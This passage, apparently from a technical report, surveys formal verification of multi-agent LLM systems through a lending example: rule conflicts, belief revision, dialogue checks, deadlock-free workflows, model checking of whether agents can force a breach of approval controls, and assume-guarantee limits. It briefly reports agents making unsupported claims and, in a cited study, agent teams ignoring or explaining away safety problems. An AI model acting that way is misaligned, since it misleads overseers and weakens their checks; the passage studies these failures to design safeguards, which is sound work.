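All of these methods need formal rules and explicit priorities. It would be easier to show a language model the two rules and ask which should prevail. The model could also consider each rule's purpose, which these methods don't.

To do this well, the model first has to recognise a duty. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation, with and without words such as "must" and "ought to". Among everyday sentences that the researchers had classed as containing no obligation, OpenAI's GPT-4o found one in 2% without these words and 98% with them. Negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect.

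Some increase is reasonable, because "must" makes a sentence sound more like a duty. People also responded to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

The opposite error, missing a real duty, may matter more to a lender. When the researchers showed GPT-4o sentences from a collection about real duties without the obligation words, it recognised only 6% of them as duties. Policy manuals often state duties this way, as in "Decisions go out within seven days." The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Park and colleagues also reduced the bias by giving the models worked examples together with reasoning.

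To weigh conflicting rules properly, a model must also find all the relevant ones. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga) reports a test in which four models searched 377 provisions from three treaties on marine biodiversity to answer 15 legal questions. The best model found only 53% of the provisions it should have, and 77% of those it returned were relevant. It mainly missed benefit-sharing duties that depend on several overlapping conditions, which is also where the treaties interact in the most complicated ways.

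Language models can instead supply the inputs to a fixed procedure. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that works partly this way. When an agent works without supervision, a language model scores the agent's output for safety, and a deterministic procedure then applies the agent's norms and logs the axioms it used. The procedure gives the same verdict for the same inputs, but a bad score can still lead to a bad verdict. Brady doesn't claim that it guarantees safety, and the evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days.

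### Consistent is not the same as right

A resolver can guarantee that it applied the stated priorities but not that they are the right ones, and an error in them may be hard to see. Joyce defines the later-rule principle in the usual way, but the formula meant to implement it, as written, favours older rules because it gives a rule one point for every conflicting rule that came *after* it. The proof that the output is admissible still holds despite this error, because it works for any scoring formula.

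A few test cases would have exposed the mistake. The lender could have its lawyers and credit officers decide some conflicts by hand, including awkward ones like the one involving trainee doctors, and check whether the resolver reaches the same decisions. For each real conflict, the lender should also record which rule gave way, which priority decided it, and who approved that priority, so that an auditor who disagrees can see what to change.

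### Declining to decide

Sometimes nobody has set a priority, and the law leaves the question open. For example, if our applicant's covering letter explains where the deposit came from, it might be part of the due-diligence records that the lender must keep, or it might be a personal letter that the lender must erase. Nanda and colleagues argue that a system should report such a question as open instead of choosing an answer, and they call this approach formal irresolution.

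They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty in a model. More training data can help a model that doesn't know the law, but it can't answer a question the law has left open. A system that picks one reading without mentioning the other makes a choice that belongs to people with legal authority. It also disadvantages anyone without a lawyer, who may never learn that another reading exists. The applicant could be in that position if the lender replies only that it must keep the letter.

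Nanda and colleagues propose three kinds of output. If the rules clearly support one answer, the system gives it. If they compete, it sets out the competing duties and states that the law is contested. If it may have missed something, it reports that its search is incomplete. To detect gaps, it could check whether any provision it found refers to one it didn't find.

This check would have missed the gap in the lender's first encoding of the GDPR, because the paragraph that creates the duty to erase doesn't refer to the paragraph with the exceptions. The exceptions paragraph refers to the duty paragraph, so the system would also have to look for provisions that refer to the ones it found.

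So far the proposal is only an argument with a worked example, and nobody has shown that a system can reliably tell contested questions from settled ones. Courts eventually answer many of these questions, but the lender has to act before they do.

Referring cases to people also adds to their workload. At 10,000 applications a year, the lender receives about 40 per working day. If the resolver refers 5% of them, the underwriter gets two extra files a day. If it refers half, the underwriter gets 20, which is their entire daily capacity, and letters start to go out late. People who face a long queue of referrals may also start approving them without much thought.

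The lender can reduce the number of conflicts people must decide by settling each type only once. When the credit committee decides what to do about ten-year customers over the ceiling, its decision becomes a new priority, and the resolver can handle later cases itself. Until then, the agents need an interim rule, because deadlines still apply while a person decides. The lender should generally prefer the action it can reverse. With the disputed letter, it can restrict access and ask its lawyers promptly, since it can still erase the letter next week but can't recover it after erasing it.

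## How can a system detect that its agents' beliefs do not fit together?

Even if the lender has settled every conflict between its rules, its agents can get facts wrong, because each works from its own messages, documents and memory. Two agents may contradict each other, as when the intake agent reports monthly debts of 2,300 and the credit agent reports 2,000. An agent may also claim something its evidence doesn't support. For example, the compliance agent may write that the employer has confirmed the applicant's salary although nobody has contacted the employer.

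An agent may also act on a fact that someone has since corrected. Suppose the intake agent overlooked a monthly allowance of 500 and now corrects our applicant's income from 5,000 to 5,500. Debts are now 41.8% of income, which is under the ceiling, but the credit agent still has the old figure, so it refuses the loan. Finally, the agents may reach an inconsistent verdict together even when each agent is consistent on its own.

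A solver can find some conflicts between agents' beliefs if somebody gives it the right statements. It is harder to track what each agent believes, on what grounds, and whether those grounds still hold.

### What an agent knows

Epistemic logic describes an agent's knowledge by listing the situations, called possible worlds, that the agent can't tell apart. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. It believes a statement if the statement is true in the most plausible of those worlds. An agent can therefore believe a false statement but can't know one. For example, the credit agent believes that the income is 5,000 but doesn't know it.

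The logic can also describe what agents know about each other's knowledge. The usual example is a puzzle about three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Since each forehead is muddy or clean, there are eight possible worlds.

Their father says that at least one child is muddy, which rules out the world where all three are clean. Each child then says, "I don't know whether I'm muddy." A child who saw two clean foreheads would have known, so these answers rule out the three worlds with only one muddy child. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, which fits only one of the four remaining worlds, so she now knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way. When they both say so, Carol knows that she is clean, because otherwise Alice would have seen two muddy foreheads and could not have been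 sure.

The lender could use this logic to require that the letter-writing agent send nothing until it knows that the credit agent knows the current income. Putting the correction in a shared file isn't enough, because the credit agent may not have read it.

However, the definitions assume perfect reasoners. Under them, an agent that knows the income, the debts and the ceiling also knows whether the applicant is over the ceiling, because the answer is the same in every world it considers possible. A language model can be given all three numbers and still get the division wrong.

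*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses possible worlds to prove a limit on what agents can work out for themselves. An agent can guarantee a correct action only if some action is correct in every world that fits what it has seen. The credit agent can't tell a world where the income is still 5,000 from one where somebody has corrected it, but only the first requires a refusal. If an agent can't tell k worlds apart and no action is correct in more than one of them, even the best guessing strategy can't guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

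Heng tested this with 40 tasks about a shared setting that teams had changed, reverted and changed again. A language model solved all 40 when it could see the last event, but only between 12 and 17 when it couldn't, which is not significantly better than guessing among three possibilities. Longer reasoning, majority votes and separate reviewer roles didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. Likewise, if none of the lender's agents has seen the correction, they could discuss the application for hours without discovering it.

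### Checking stated beliefs with a solver

To compare agents' beliefs, a system needs them in a form it can process. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tested three agents in a game where they delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent stated its beliefs about the game before acting. The system translated these statements into a logic program, which is a set of facts and rules, and a solver called Clingo checked the logic program for contradictions.

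When Clingo found a contradiction, the system searched for a minimal set of conflicting statements. A language model explained the conflict in English, and the agent could retry up to three times.

The results varied among the five older models tested. GPT-4o did well with or without these steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it both stated its beliefs and predicted what the other agents would do. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved when it only made predictions, but did worse when it also had to state its beliefs.

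The experiment can't show how much the solver, Clingo, contributed, because the system always checked the beliefs of the agents that stated them. It also measured the health of the districts, not how many contradictions Clingo caught or missed. Since the system checked each agent's private beliefs separately, it would not have detected two agents disagreeing.

To find such disagreements, the lender would have to pool its agents' statements, and the result would depend on how the translation names the variables. If the translation stores both 2,300 and 2,000 as "monthly debts", the solver reports a contradiction. But the credit agent may have excluded the car loan with four payments remaining, in which case each figure is right under its own definition. If the translation gives the figures different names, the solver reports no contradiction, even if one agent misread the file.

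The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes ways to combine conflicting sources, which the lender could use to settle a contradiction. Suppose a tax return and a bank statement put the income at 5,500, and a payslip puts it at 5,000. One method looks for the largest consistent sets of statements. It leaves the income open, because either figure is consistent with the rest of the file. Other methods count how many sources support each figure, and would probably choose 5,500. But counting makes sense only if the sources are equally reliable and independent, so three agents that read the same faulty summary should count as one source.

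In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak propose a way to recognise disagreements that more discussion can't remove. In one of their simulations, a coordinating agent assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 to four possible verdicts on a new technology. Another agent's training data is too old for it to distinguish the first, second and fourth verdicts. The closest it can come to the coordinator's probabilities is to divide the total for those three, 0.90, equally, which gives 0.30 each.

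After 30 rounds, this agent had almost reached the best position available to it but was still measurably short of the coordinator's position. A gap like this suggests that the agent needs newer data rather than more discussion. So far, the method has worked only in two small invented scenarios, and a designer has to specify in advance what each agent can't distinguish.

### Withdrawing conclusions when a fact changes

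According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when a trusted correction contradicts an agent's belief, the agent should remove that belief and any others that may depend on it, add the new one, and work out what follows. An agent that merely adds "the income is 5,500" to its notes may still have "the ratio is 46%" there, based on the old income.

He and colleagues built a program that records these dependencies. A language model, which they call the Interpreter, reads each message and classifies it as one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. Conventional software then updates a dependency map, which shows what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. The credit agent's refusal would appear as a chain:

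> Income is 5,000 and debts are 2,300 → the ratio is 46% → the applicant is over the ceiling → refuse

When the intake agent corrects the income, the program marks the old figure as abandoned. Before anyone sends the letter, the program follows the links backwards from "refuse", reaches the abandoned figure and reports that the refusal is no longer supported. It can also follow the links forwards from the old figure to find everything that depends on it. A finding that the applicant's passport is genuine has no link to the income, so it is unaffected.

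The program has to follow the whole chain, because the refusal doesn't rest directly on the income. In a test with 64 scenarios where the correct dependencies were known, following the links for only one step gave the right set of affected claims in 13 scenarios, while following them to the end did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to find the chain in a much longer text. But the program needs no language model for this step and takes less than a microsecond.

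An ungrounded conclusion can still be correct. If the corrected income were 5,100, the ratio would be 45.1% and the lender would have to refuse, but the program would flag the refusal anyway. It would also flag a refusal that had a second, independent reason, because it requires every recorded support to hold. Truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, can store alternative justifications and keep a belief as long as one of them holds. When a flag is unnecessary, the lender only has to redo the calculation.

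He and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the conclusions that the map shows as depending on a withdrawn claim. But the map can be wrong. If the intake agent writes "the income is 5,500" without mentioning the earlier figure, the rules for the eight operations treat this as a further observation, not a revision. The system then keeps both incomes and the refusal. The lender should therefore require its agents to name the record that each correction replaces.

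The system can also accept unsupported claims. A statement with no record to support it fails the check, so the compliance agent's claim about the employer should fail. But if that agent has already made the claim in a message, the Interpreter may have recorded it as an observation, because the method assumes that assertions are sincere. Later conclusions can then depend on it. The lender could prevent this by accepting observations only from tools, such as the one that fetches credit reports.

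The researchers also tested, on three benchmarks, whether the map helps language models answer questions. They compared it with retrieval, which searches the earlier text for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. ReviseQA has 930 logic scenarios, each with seven successive edits. In FactConsolidation, a model reads a long stream of facts, 35% to 40% of which are later replaced, and must give the current values. BEAM has 20 questions about each of 20 long conversations.

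| Test | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits all correct (GPT-4o) | 51% | 63% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits correct (GPT-4o) | 24% | 35% |
| FactConsolidation, one fact needed (five models) | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| FactConsolidation, several linked facts needed (five models) | 4–13% | 64–74% |
| BEAM score, a premise was later revised (five models) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| BEAM score, every premise still stands (five models) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

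The map helps most when facts are often replaced and the answer depends on several of them, and it makes no difference when nothing has changed. A loan file that is being corrected probably resembles FactConsolidation more than BEAM. However, these tests measure whether answers are correct, not how often the program would catch a refusal like the credit agent's.

On ReviseQA and FactConsolidation, the map in the table used updates that the tests supply in structured form. Extracting them from the raw text with GPT-4o made little difference, but those texts are tidy. He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn conversation between three engineers tracing a fault. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the best Interpreter overall, classified 63% of the turns exactly right. On the four turns that changed a claim's standing or the set of topics, it scored 30% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Corrections matter most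 here, though newer models may well do better.

### Verifying a dialogue

*No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, AAMAS, 2026) proposes checking a language-model agent's conversation as a whole. A verification agent either questions the language-model agent or observes its conversation with a person. It treats the dialogue as a series of moves that open a topic, assert something or close the topic. Each assertion has a conclusion and its support, and becomes a rule of the form "if the support holds, so does the conclusion".

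The verifier combines three sets of statements: P, the rules of the dialogue; D, what the agent asserted; and V, the properties that the agent should have. The agent passes if no contradiction follows from them:

> P ∪ D ∪ V ⊬ ⊥

The symbol ∪ joins the sets, ⊬ means "does not prove", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. In the paper's example, an agent first asserts that p leads to q and later that q leads to r, while V requires that r not follow from p. The two assertions together break this requirement, though neither does alone.

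At the lender, the compliance agent might tell the underwriter that a salary on a payslip counts as confirmed, and later that a confirmed salary needs no call to the employer. If the lender requires more evidence than a payslip before anyone can skip the call, the check fails. Someone then has to find out whether the cause is either assertion, an illegal move in the dialogue, or a badly written requirement.

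No experiments have tested the proposal. Nieves and colleagues list four open problems: how to map untidy conversations onto formal moves reliably, how verifiers can model a dialogue's effect on the person in it, how they can handle uncertainty and gradual shifts in belief, and how to produce evidence that an auditor can inspect. Another weakness is that an agent can satisfy the condition by asserting very little, or by asserting falsehoods that agree with each other.

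### When a majority contradicts itself

Suppose the lender has three agents advise the underwriter on exceptions. Its policy is to recommend an exception if, and only if, the applicant's income is secure and the debts are about to fall. The agents vote on all three questions:

| | Income secure? | Debts about to fall? | Recommend an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
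| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent follows the policy, but the majority votes break it by accepting both conditions and rejecting the exception. This can happen because different agents make up the two majorities. Agents 1 and 2 think the income is secure, and agents 1 and 3 think the debts will fall. Only agent 1 thinks both, so the exception gets one vote out of three.

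List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. With three conditions, a group can even reject a proposal unanimously although a majority accepts each condition. In List and Pettit's example, three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A different majority accepts each of three claims, that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work and that the loss is bearable, yet all three employees vote against the plan.

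A checker has to test all three majority answers together with the policy, because checking pairs would miss the inconsistency, just as it would miss a conflict among three rules. The checker also has to keep earlier verdicts, because a group can accept the conditions months before it votes on the conclusion, as List and Pettit point out.

The lender could follow the votes on the two conditions, but then the agents would recommend an exception that two of them oppose. It could instead follow the final vote and refuse the exception, although the record would show that the applicant met both conditions. The lender should choose which rule to use before the vote, because choosing once the votes are known also decides the outcome.

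No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem, proved by Dietrich and List in 2007, about questions linked like these. Suppose a voting rule accepts any consistent and complete set of individual answers, always gives consistent and complete group answers, decides each question only by the votes on that question, and respects unanimity. Then it must always copy the answers of one particular member. The theorem does not apply if the lender lets the conditions decide, because the votes on the exception no longer count. The lender could also accept incomplete answers and send splits like this one to the underwriter, which seems better when they are rare.

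Heng describes a related fault in which information changes as agents pass it around. For example, one agent might convert an annual salary of 60,000 to 5,000 a month. A second divides by four to get 1,250 a week, and a third multiplies by 52 to get 65,000 a year. Each conversion looks plausible, and reversing any one of them gives back the number it started from. Only a check around the whole loop reveals the extra 5,000. At that salary, our original applicant's ratio would be 42.5%, and the lender would wrongly approve the loan.

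### When probabilities don't add up

Contradictions can be harder to see when agents report probabilities. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four language models for the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. Each model assessed one of four sectors, which together covered every possibility. Their answers should have added up to 1, but came to 2.5.

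Kotawala measures the fault as the distance between the reported probabilities and the nearest set that obeys all the constraints. When the probabilities must add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from each usually gives that nearest set. Here the amount is 0.375 for each of the four, so the distance is √(4 × 0.375²), or 0.75. Kotawala also proves that individually coherent agents are guaranteed to be coherent together only if no constraint links one agent's questions to another's.

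The main experiment covered 1,876 combinations of linked questions and models. Counting even tiny discrepancies, the combined answers were incoherent in 94% of cases where several probabilities had to add up to 1, 66% where one question negated the other, 43% for "or" questions and 33% for "and" questions. In a second run with stronger models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets that had to add up to 1 were incoherent, but only 43% had a distance from coherence above 0.05. The average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

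Giving the models web search results made the average slightly worse. Telling them about the other possible outcomes helped, but 53% of the sets still had a distance above 0.05, compared with 15% when another language model combined the answers. The mathematical repair removed the problem in about a millisecond, but it had an unfair advantage because Kotawala gave it the exact constraints. A strong reasoning model that could consult the others repeatedly also produced coherent answers in all 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven times as many calls.

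Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose one of the lender's agents puts the chance of default at 0.2 and another puts the chance of no default at 0.9. The repair changes these to 0.15 and 0.85. If the true chance of default is 0.4, the total squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.125. Kotawala proves that this error always falls when the true probabilities obey the constraints. But the estimate of default, which the lender cares about, has moved further from the truth.

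Someone also has to declare the constraints for the repair to work. Without a rule that "default" and "no default" exclude each other, the program finds nothing to repair.

### What agents say and what they do

All of these methods work from what agents say. As Nieves and colleagues note, language-model agents keep no explicit record of beliefs or intentions that a verifier could rely on, so the beliefs an agent states may not match what determines its next action.

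When asked for the applicant's income, the credit agent may answer 5,500 but still refuse the loan because an old summary with the 46% ratio remains in its instructions. A checker can catch this by comparing the refusal with what the stated figures imply. But the checker would have found nothing wrong if, before the correction, the agent had refused because of the applicant's postcode and given the 46% ratio as its reason, since that ratio would have supported the refusal.

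To catch outdated facts, the lender can rely less on what agents say. Ordinary software can record which version of the file each agent last read and, in line with Heng's results, reject any decision if the file has changed since then. This would stop the credit agent's refusal. But once the agent has read the new version, its decisions pass the check even if it keeps using the old income.

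## What can be proved about how the agents coordinate and the software around them?

Nobody can prove what a language model will write next, but the lender can prove a good deal without knowing it. Its proof about approvals relied only on the code that clears files, so it holds whatever the agents write. The same method works for a whole team. The designer treats each call to a language model as a box with unknown contents that takes inputs of known types and returns an output of a known type, such as a number or a yes or no. The proof concerns everything outside the boxes, such as who sends messages to whom and which actions have to wait for others.

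### Agents that wait forever

Suppose the intake agent decides whether an applicant is self-employed. If so, a tax agent studies the accounts and sends a report to the compliance agent. If not, there is no report. A compliance agent that always waits for the report will wait forever on an employee's file, which programmers call a deadlock. Removing the wait would make it judge self-employed applicants without the report. Tests can easily miss the deadlock because it may depend on which branch a case takes or which message arrives first.

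*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a way to rule out deadlocks by construction. In its program, ZipperGen, the designer writes one workflow for the whole team, made up of messages, actions, conditionals and loops. An action can be a call to a language model, a tool call or a human decision, and ZipperGen treats all three as boxes. Each conditional or loop has an owner, the one participant who decides which way it goes.

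ZipperGen then splits the global workflow into a local program for each participant. A message from A to B becomes a "send" in A's program and a "receive" in B's, and does not appear in any other program. At a conditional, the owner's program also sends a short control message to everyone who takes part in either branch, and their programs wait for it. At the lender, the intake agent owns the conditional on whether the applicant is self-employed, so its control message determines whether the compliance agent's program waits for a tax report.

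Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs together do what the global workflow specifies. Every run of the global workflow corresponds to a run of the local programs, and every complete run of the local programs, with the control messages removed, corresponds to a run of the global workflow. They also prove that the local programs are deadlock-free, meaning that any partial run can continue to a complete one. Proving this is difficult because participants finish a stage at different times. For example, the letter-writing agent may already be in stage two while the tax agent is still in stage one. Their "Zipper lemma" shows that stage one can always finish in a way that fits whatever has already happened in stage two. The proof assistant Lean has checked all of these results.

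The theorem covers runs that end. It assumes that every loop eventually stops, and it doesn't help if a language model never returns an answer or the underwriter never opens the file. It also doesn't cover time limits, which Bollig and colleagues leave for future work, so a deadlock-free system can still miss the lender's seven-day deadline.

ZipperGen can also have a language model write a workflow during a run. It then checks the workflow's syntax and types and splits it in the same way, so the same guarantee applies. In a small test, models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents and make the whole answer 0 if a division by zero came up. All ten workflows written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were valid and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The faulty ones set only the result of the division to 0 and returned −10.

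### A review that nobody waits for

An example from the same paper shows that coordination can be free of deadlocks and still unsafe. A planning agent writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the planning agent sends the plan to a human reviewer, who sends comments to a coordinating agent. Either way, the planning agent also sends the plan to an executing agent, which carries it out without waiting for a review and reports to the coordinating agent. The coordinating agent waits for the report and any comments before it writes a summary.

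Bollig and colleagues note that the review affects the final summary but does not block the executing agent. If the plan is to send an approval letter, our applicant may receive the letter before the reviewer has read the plan. The theorem still holds, because every message arrives and every agent finishes.

The lender can prevent this by making the underwriter the owner of the decision that leads to the letter:

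> The underwriter reviews the file and signs or declines. If the underwriter signs, the letter-writing agent sends the approval. Otherwise, it sends the refusal.

The letter-writing agent takes part in both branches, so its local program has to wait for the underwriter's control message. ZipperGen preserves this order when it splits the workflow, but the designer has to write the order in because ZipperGen can't infer that the lender wants it.

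Another weakness of the example is that the planning agent decides whether its own plan needs review. If the agent wrongly judges the plan to be harmless, no human reviews it. At the lender, the code that compares debts with income should make that decision.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many developers build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, where the workflow is already a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to a language model or a human decision, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks and searches it for faults without running any agent. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority e-mails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the path that leads to the dead end.

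Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows. Five (27%) had structural defects, such as dead ends or a brainstorming loop with no way out. Ten (55%) failed a policy that requires human approval, but the reported precision implies that only three of these were clear faults, while six were debatable and one was a false alarm. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known faults, so these percentages don't show how common such faults are in real systems. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, far larger than the 18 workflows, which had 5 to 12 nodes each.

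By default, the approval policy requires only that the workflow contain a human step somewhere, so the lender would pass even if its only human step dealt with complaints. A stricter option removes every human step from the graph and checks whether any route to a sensitive tool remains. For the lender's approval tool, this check would find a route, because applicants under the ceiling don't need a signature. The graph contains no incomes or debts, so the check can't distinguish this legitimate route from a dangerous one. The lender could split the tool in two, one for standard approvals and one for exceptions, and require a human step only before the exceptions tool. Ordinary code would then have to ensure that the standard tool refuses anyone above the ceiling.

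Agentproof's results also depend on how steps are named and rules are worded. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called "underwriter sign-off" as a call to a language model. It can also check rules about order, and it found a missing review that ten random runs of the workflow had not exposed. But one of the sample rules, meant to require approval for software deployments, is written so that the approval must *follow* the deployment. If a lender copied this pattern, the check would accept an underwriter's signature dated a week after the letter.

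These results hold only for the graph that Agentproof searched. If the system adds agents or changes routes while it runs, as some frameworks allow, the lender would have to repeat the check.

### Who can bring about a breach?

A graph search shows whether a bad outcome is possible, but the lender may also want to know who could cause it. The lender might accept that an underwriter can approve a bad loan by signing carelessly, but not that two agents can approve one by acting together.

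Researchers on multi-agent systems have a language for such questions, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed. It is still the dominant specification language in tools for verifying such systems, according to Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. Its formulas put a group of agents in double brackets, followed by a goal:

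> ⟨⟨intake, letter⟩⟩ F breach

F stands for "eventually". The formula is true if the intake and letter-writing agents have a strategy that eventually leads to a breach, whatever everybody else does, so the lender wants it to be false.

A model checker works backwards from the goal. It starts with all the states in which a breach has occurred, then keeps adding every state from which the two agents can force a move into this set, until there are none left to add. If the set includes the starting state, the formula is true.

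Without its freeze on the figures, the lender's clearing procedure allows a breach, which is an approval above the ceiling with no signature. The search works backwards from that breach. One step earlier, the file is cleared with debts above the ceiling, and the letter-writing agent can send the approval. Before that, the file is cleared with debts below the ceiling, and the intake agent can correct them upwards. Earlier still, the file is uncleared with debts below the ceiling, and the comparison code will clear it automatically. The intake agent can produce such a file from any new application by leaving out a debt, so the two agents can bring about a breach. With the freeze, the intake agent cannot change a cleared file, and the search never gets back to a new application.

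If the checker finds that the agents can't force a breach, the result holds however clever or badly behaved they are, because the search covers every strategy they could use. A breach may still happen if the underwriter could stop it but doesn't. A positive result, such as that the compliance agent *can* always prevent a breach, is less useful because it shows only that a suitable strategy exists, and the language model may not follow it.

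Albayaydh and Zhao found a gap of this kind in auctions designed so that bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One language model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although the mathematics of the auction was the same for both.

### Too many states

When the agents have full information, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of possible moves in the model. The model can be enormous, so the check can still be slow. Checking ATL*, a richer version that allows more complicated goals, takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case.

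Suppose each of the lender's five participants (four agents and an underwriter) can be at one of four stages with a file. One file then has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations of stages. Two files in progress have about a million and four have over a trillion, and the lender receives about 40 applications a day. This growth is called state explosion, and it happens because the numbers of states of separate parts multiply. Message queues make it worse, since a queue without a maximum length has infinitely many possible contents.

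Designers keep models manageable by leaving out detail. For many questions, the model can replace income and debts with a single true-or-false variable, "within the ceiling". Checking one file is enough if the files don't affect each other, but they compete for the underwriter's time, so a model with one file would miss the conflict caused by the daily limit on reviews. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while still leaving the agents useful.

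ZipperGen avoids the state explosion because its proof follows the workflow's structure instead of listing states. The combined size of the local programs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the workflow times the number of participants. But ZipperGen proves only a few fixed properties and can't be used to check arbitrary claims about which agents can force which outcomes.

### What agents can't see

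So far we have assumed that the agents can see the whole state. In practice, the compliance agent may not know whether the underwriter has signed a paper form that nobody has scanned yet. It then has no strategy that is right whether or not the form has been signed, just as Heng's teams had none when they couldn't see the last event.

This makes checking much harder. Agents that react only to what they currently see have finitely many strategies, but an agent with three possible moves in each of 20 distinguishable situations already has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The general problem is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem that solvers are built for.

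If agents can also remember everything they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable for groups of two or more, so no program can answer every such question correctly. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a proof in 2011. Two agents have to coordinate over histories of any length, without knowing what the other has seen. A designer can set up this game so that the agents succeed only by spelling out each step of an arbitrary computer program. A checker for these games could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

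The problem is decidable again if there is only one agent, if the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees, or if memory has a fixed limit. Language models meet the last condition because they can process only a limited amount of text at a time, but there are far too many possible texts to search.

If the intake and letter-writing agents can't force a breach with full information, they can't force one with partial information either, because seeing less doesn't let them do more. The lender can therefore rule out breaches with the easier check, which assumes full information. It needs the harder check, which assumes partial information, only when it relies on an agent being able to do something.

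### When two limits of 10,000 make 20,000

One way to keep models small is to verify each agent separately, but separate guarantees may not add up to the one the lender needs. Say the lender may pay a client no more than 10,000 a day without a human signature. One agent releases money for building work, and another refunds fees. The lender has proved that each of them never pays a client more than 10,000 a day. Write x for the building payments and y for the refunds:

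> x ≤ 10,000 and y ≤ 10,000, so x + y ≤ 20,000

Both proofs are correct, but if both agents pay the full amount on the same day, the client receives twice the limit, because the rule applies to the total and neither proof covers it.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have used since the 1980s, deals with this by making each part's dependence on the others explicit. For each part, somebody states what it guarantees and what it assumes about everything else, then proves the guarantee from the assumption. The last step is to show that the other parts really do provide what it assumed:

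The refund agent pays at most 3,000, whatever the other agents do. If refunds are at most 3,000, the building agent keeps the total to at most 10,000. Together, these two properties imply that the total is at most 10,000.

The building agent can meet this condition by paying at most 7,000. The method also helps with state explosion because it checks each agent separately. Two parts with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states, but two separate proofs need to consider only about 2,000, plus any that the assumptions add.

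A fixed split is wasteful because the building agent can't pay 8,000 even on a day without refunds. The lender could instead have both agents draw on a shared daily balance. Each agent then assumes that all payments go through the balance and that the software checks and reduces it in a single step. If checking and reducing are separate steps, both agents can see 10,000 available and each can pay the full amount. The first assumption also fails if someone adds a third agent that pays loyalty bonuses from another account.

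Assumptions are circular when each agent may keep within its share only as long as the other does. Reasoning from them is sound for rules about what must never happen, provided that both agents start within their shares and each keeps to its own at every step as long as the other has done so up to then, because neither can then be the first to break the rule. But it fails for rules about what must eventually happen. If the credit agent promises to send its report once the compliance agent has sent a request, and the compliance agent promises to send a request once it has the report, neither breaks its promise if nothing is ever sent.

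A language model can't provide any of these guarantees by itself, because it may output anything. They have to come from the payment tools' code or from software that enforces a protocol on the agents as they run.

### Well-behaved agents, less safe teams

Developers who train a language model to behave safely usually test it alone, which doesn't establish that a team of such models is safe.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this assumption can fail, and traced much of the difference between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check for safety failures in the system as a whole. They were also more likely to ignore problems that came up, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's job. The gap between single agents and teams showed no clear trend as models became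 more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

In assume-guarantee terms, each agent assumes another has checked, but no agent is required to check. At the lender, the credit agent might assume that the intake agent checked the payslip for forgery, while the intake agent leaves that check to compliance.

Having agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system, did, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety specifications. Both measures give an agent an explicit duty. However, the evidence is experimental, and Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent's behaviour as the standard, which can also be unsafe. The lender could also write the forgery check into its workflow, so that no file reaches the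 credit agent without it. The lender could then prove that the check always takes place, but not that the language model does it well.

### Proofs about the code

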